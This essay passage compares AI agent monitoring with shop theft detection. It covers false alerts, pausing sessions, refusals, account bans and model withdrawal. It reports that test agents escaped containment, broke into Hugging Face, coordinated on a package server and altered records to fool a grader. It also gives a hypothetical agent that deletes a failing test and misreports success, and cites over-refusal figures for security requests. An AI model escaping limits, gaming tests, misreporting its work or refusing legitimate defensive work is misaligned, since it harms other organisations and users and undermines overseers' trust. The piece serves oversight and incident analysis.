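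An update can also suddenly change the rate of false flags. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a developer blog post, reports that in July 2026 a new version of the Codex reviewer flagged ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft, and that OpenAI withdrew it within four days. A company can catch such a mistake before release by running the new version on a few thousand saved sessions that people have judged innocent.

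### Pausing the session

Blocking one action does little against an agent that reaches a forbidden result through many harmless-looking steps. OpenAI therefore built a monitor for long sessions. It can pause the whole session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alert is false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

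The amount of work lost to a false alert depends mostly on how soon someone reviews it. If the monitor pauses an agent at 11 pm and its user reads the alert at 9 am, the user loses ten hours of the agent's work, even if the alert takes two minutes to dismiss. A company can shorten the delay by having someone on call during long sessions.

Failing to pause can do far more harm. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were scanning the research network during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders correctly traced the activity to the test and also saw that the agents were using a software package server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

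The agents kept going and crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within a week, agents had escaped through a different flaw and broken into Hugging Face, so a pause on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. It would have helped only if staff had used the time to work out what the agents were doing.

OpenAI has now reversed the burden of proof for its most severe alerts. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alert that they can't disprove in time delays the researchers running the experiment. That delay seems worth risking in a test of hacking skills, but not for an agent that is correcting spelling.

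### Refusing a request

False flags do more harm to outsiders when a monitor judges a person's request. After the July attack, Hugging Face's security staff tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

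The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days they said it would usually take. The false alerts therefore delayed them somewhat during an emergency. A smaller company without the hardware might have had to do the analysis by hand.

Other security researchers had complained about Fable within days of its release in June. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said it refused even to read a security-related blog post, and Matt Suiche said a request for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Their comments to TechCrunch and on social media appear in a Ukrainian article, Сизов's *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (2026). Fable passes such requests to an older model, so the user often gets a weaker answer instead of none.

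Developers have responded by vetting people in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack, and Anthropic offers several levels of access for security work. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block work they are allowed to do. Vetting also takes time, so a company needs to apply before it is attacked.

### Closing an account

Account bans are the closest thing in AI monitoring to a shop's watchlist, because they affect everything the person tries to do afterwards. Anthropic published how many accounts it banned and how many bans it reversed on appeal in its report for late 2025, and later in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

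| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The success rate of appeals tripled, which could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The figures cover bans for every reason, including using the service from an unsupported country, so they do not measure the accuracy of any one monitor.

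The 0.37% is also a poor estimate of how many bans were wrong, because only about one banned account in 29 appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true number is probably much lower, since a spammer who has lost 1,000 accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic could estimate it by having staff review 1,000 randomly chosen bans that nobody appealed.

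A customer banned by Anthropic may lose a tool she needs for her job, although she isn't made to leave a shop in front of her neighbours. She can appeal through a form that Anthropic makes available only to people logged in to the banned account.

### Withdrawing or retraining the model

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable over cybersecurity concerns. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* attributes the decision at least partly to a report that users could get around the model's safeguards. Everyone lost access, including people using it to defend their systems. The model returned two weeks later with a new safeguard that Anthropic said would reject some harmless requests, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). After two weeks without the model,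 users therefore faced more false alerts.

A developer bears more of the disruption itself when it withdraws a model that only its own staff use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage (OpenAI, 2026). It also stopped one kind of training on its next models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. These steps were disruptive, but the evidence for them was a confirmed break-in at another company.

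Retraining can be a gentler remedy. OpenAI suspended a long-running model that kept working around its restrictions, and found that it was forgetting instructions during long sessions. The company trained the model to remember them, retested it and restored limited access. But if the alerts that prompt retraining are false, the model will learn to avoid harmless acts and become less useful to every later user.

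### Which users get the false alerts

Most measured differences in false alerts are between tasks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests students sent to AI models while defending computer networks in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful.

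| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse. Results also varied widely between models, from 6.6% for Meta's Llama to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Riskier requests could explain some of that gap, but when the researchers removed the claims of permission from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. An attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can, so a model has some reason to distrust the claim, but much less reason to treat it as evidence of guilt.

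*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the request itself instead. A developer would estimate how much the answer could help an attack and how much damage it might do, then weigh both against the answer's value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. Under these rules, a model should rarely refuse a common defensive task such as hardening a server.

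Nobody seems to have published a comparison of agent monitors' false alerts by users' language. It is worth checking because researchers found in 2023 that programs for detecting AI-written text often flagged essays by non-native English speakers. Agent monitors may not have this problem, since they mainly judge actions rather than writing style. A company could test this by translating the instructions in 1,000 innocent sessions into several languages, leaving the agent's actions unchanged, and comparing how many sessions the monitor flags in each language.

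### An agent deletes a failing test

Shops struggle to tell theft from forgetfulness at the self-checkout. People who investigate a flagged AI agent have better evidence, but they still have to interpret it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that calculates delivery charges. The program has 40 automatic tests, one of which keeps failing. The agent deletes that test and reports that all tests pass, and the monitor flags the deletion.

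The reviewer should first read the test. If the test checks a charge that the company abolished last year, the agent may have been right to delete it, in which case the alert is false. If the test was valid, there are at least three possible explanations for the deletion.

| | Misunderstanding | Shortcut to a good score | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | The agent concludes that the test is out of date | The agent fails to fix the program, then removes the test to get a pass | The agent knows it should not delete the test and hides that it did |
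| What it tells the user | That it deleted an old test | Only that the tests pass | A false explanation, or a record it has altered |
| What to do | Restore the test and clarify the instructions | Restore the test, and change the scoring so that an honest failure is better than a false pass | Stop the session, save the log outside the agent's reach and check its other work |

A fourth possibility is that somebody planted an instruction in a file the agent read. Anthropic distinguishes such hijacking from overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and a model pursuing its own goals. It blocks a dangerous action whatever the cause. This is a sensible immediate response, but the company needs to know the cause to prevent it from happening again.

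Reruns can help show whether the agent deleted the test because it misunderstood, thinking the test was out of date, or as a shortcut to a pass. Suppose it deletes the test in 12 of 20 reruns with the original instructions. A good next experiment is to keep the instructions about tests the same but tell the agent that it may report the bug as unsolved without penalty. An agent that thinks the test is out of date should still delete it about as often. If the deletions nearly stop, the agent was probably taking a shortcut. Telling the agent not to delete tests would be less informative. It might cut the deletions to one in 20, but that result would fit either explanation, because both kinds of agent may obey a clear ban.

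The reviewer can look for deception by comparing the agent's reports with what it did. An agent that lists every small change except the deletion is more suspicious than one that summarizes all its changes in one careless sentence.

OpenAI found that the models that attacked Hugging Face used both shortcuts and deception. They attacked it to get the answers to test problems, and some then tried to erase or alter their records so that the automatic grader would not notice the cheating. They wrote about this openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The tampering was meant to get a better score, but a company should still treat it as deception, because an agent that tampers with one record may tamper with others.

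The tasks were part of the cause. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved problem was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Training had made things worse by sometimes rewarding agents for breaking out of their intended tools, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. A company that only punished the agents would leave both causes in place.

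Such an investigation takes a lot of work. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days to study the attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A company can't do this for every deleted test, so it should reserve full investigations for serious cases and recurring patterns.

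### Where the comparison with shops fails

A shop can't read a customer's thoughts or have her repeat her shopping trip to see whether she forgets to pay for the same item. If a company kept an agent's log, a reviewer can see every command the agent ran and often its written reasoning. The reasoning can mislead, as it did with Claude Mythos 5, but the reviewer can check it against the commands.

An agent may not repeat the flagged behaviour when it is rerun. If it deletes a valid test in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that it won't do so in any of 10 reruns. Clean reruns are therefore weak evidence that the alert was false.

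A flagged agent also doesn't suffer as Warren Rajah did at Sainsbury's. A company can pause 100 innocent agents without publicly humiliating anyone, although it may annoy their users.

The biggest difference is the harm a missed case can do. If p is the chance that an alert is correct, F the cost of responding to a false one and M the harm that a response to a correct one prevents, responding is worthwhile when:

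p > F / (F + M)

Suppose wrongly ejecting a shopper does £200 of harm and a correct ejection saves a £30 bottle of whisky. The shop should eject someone only if the alert is at least 87% likely to be right. If pausing an agent costs £50 and can prevent a £1 million break-in, the company should pause it even if the alert has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right.

These figures are invented, but they show why a precision far too low for a supermarket can be acceptable for monitoring an agent. They justify only the pause, though. If closing a customer's account does £5,000 of harm and prevents no more harm than the pause would, the company needs 100 times as much confidence to close it.

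### Where the comparison holds

The formula assumes that responding to one alert does not affect how well the next is handled, which is untrue when people have to read them. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones. Similarly, people comparing faces miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. A company that lowers its threshold to catch more real cases may catch fewer if the same person reviews every alert and gets tired. It can accept many false alerts only if a machine handles most of them or responding takes almost no effort.

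People also switch off checks that annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. This stopped the interruptions but also removed most of the protection, as happens when a shop assistant dismisses every alert on her phone.

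Missing records hide errors in both shop theft detection and AI monitoring. Rite Aid's staff left most outcomes blank, and AI companies can lose outcomes in less obvious ways. If a model refuses a student's harmless request but answers it after she rewords it, the log will show one blocked request and one allowed request. Unless somebody connects the two, the company will count the mistaken refusal as a correct one.

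A record is also useless if it doesn't reach the right person. Around 26 May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or did not understand its importance. Shops have the same problem when the manager who receives an alert can't see the footage behind the watchlist entry.

### Matching the response to the evidence

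A company can start with the cheapest response that would prevent the harm, and move to a harsher one only as the evidence improves:

1. Log every alert with the session, the version of the monitor and, later, whether the alert was right. Sample the alerts that nobody reviewed.
2. On weak evidence, block an action that would be hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company. Give the agent the reason and let it try something else.
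3. Pause the session if the blocks continue or several steps together suggest evasion. Send it to somebody who can read the whole log. If serious harm is possible, keep it paused until that person has shown that the alert is false.
4. Before calling the behaviour deceptive, check the instructions, look for planted text, compare the agent's report with its actions and rerun the session with an honest way to fail.
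5. Close a customer's account only after a person has read the evidence. In an emergency, suspend it for a day while somebody does. Tell the customer the reason, and have a different person decide the appeal.
6. Withdraw a model if the behaviour recurs across sessions and narrower limits do not stop it, or if a single confirmed case is grave enough. Retrain it only on cases that people have checked.
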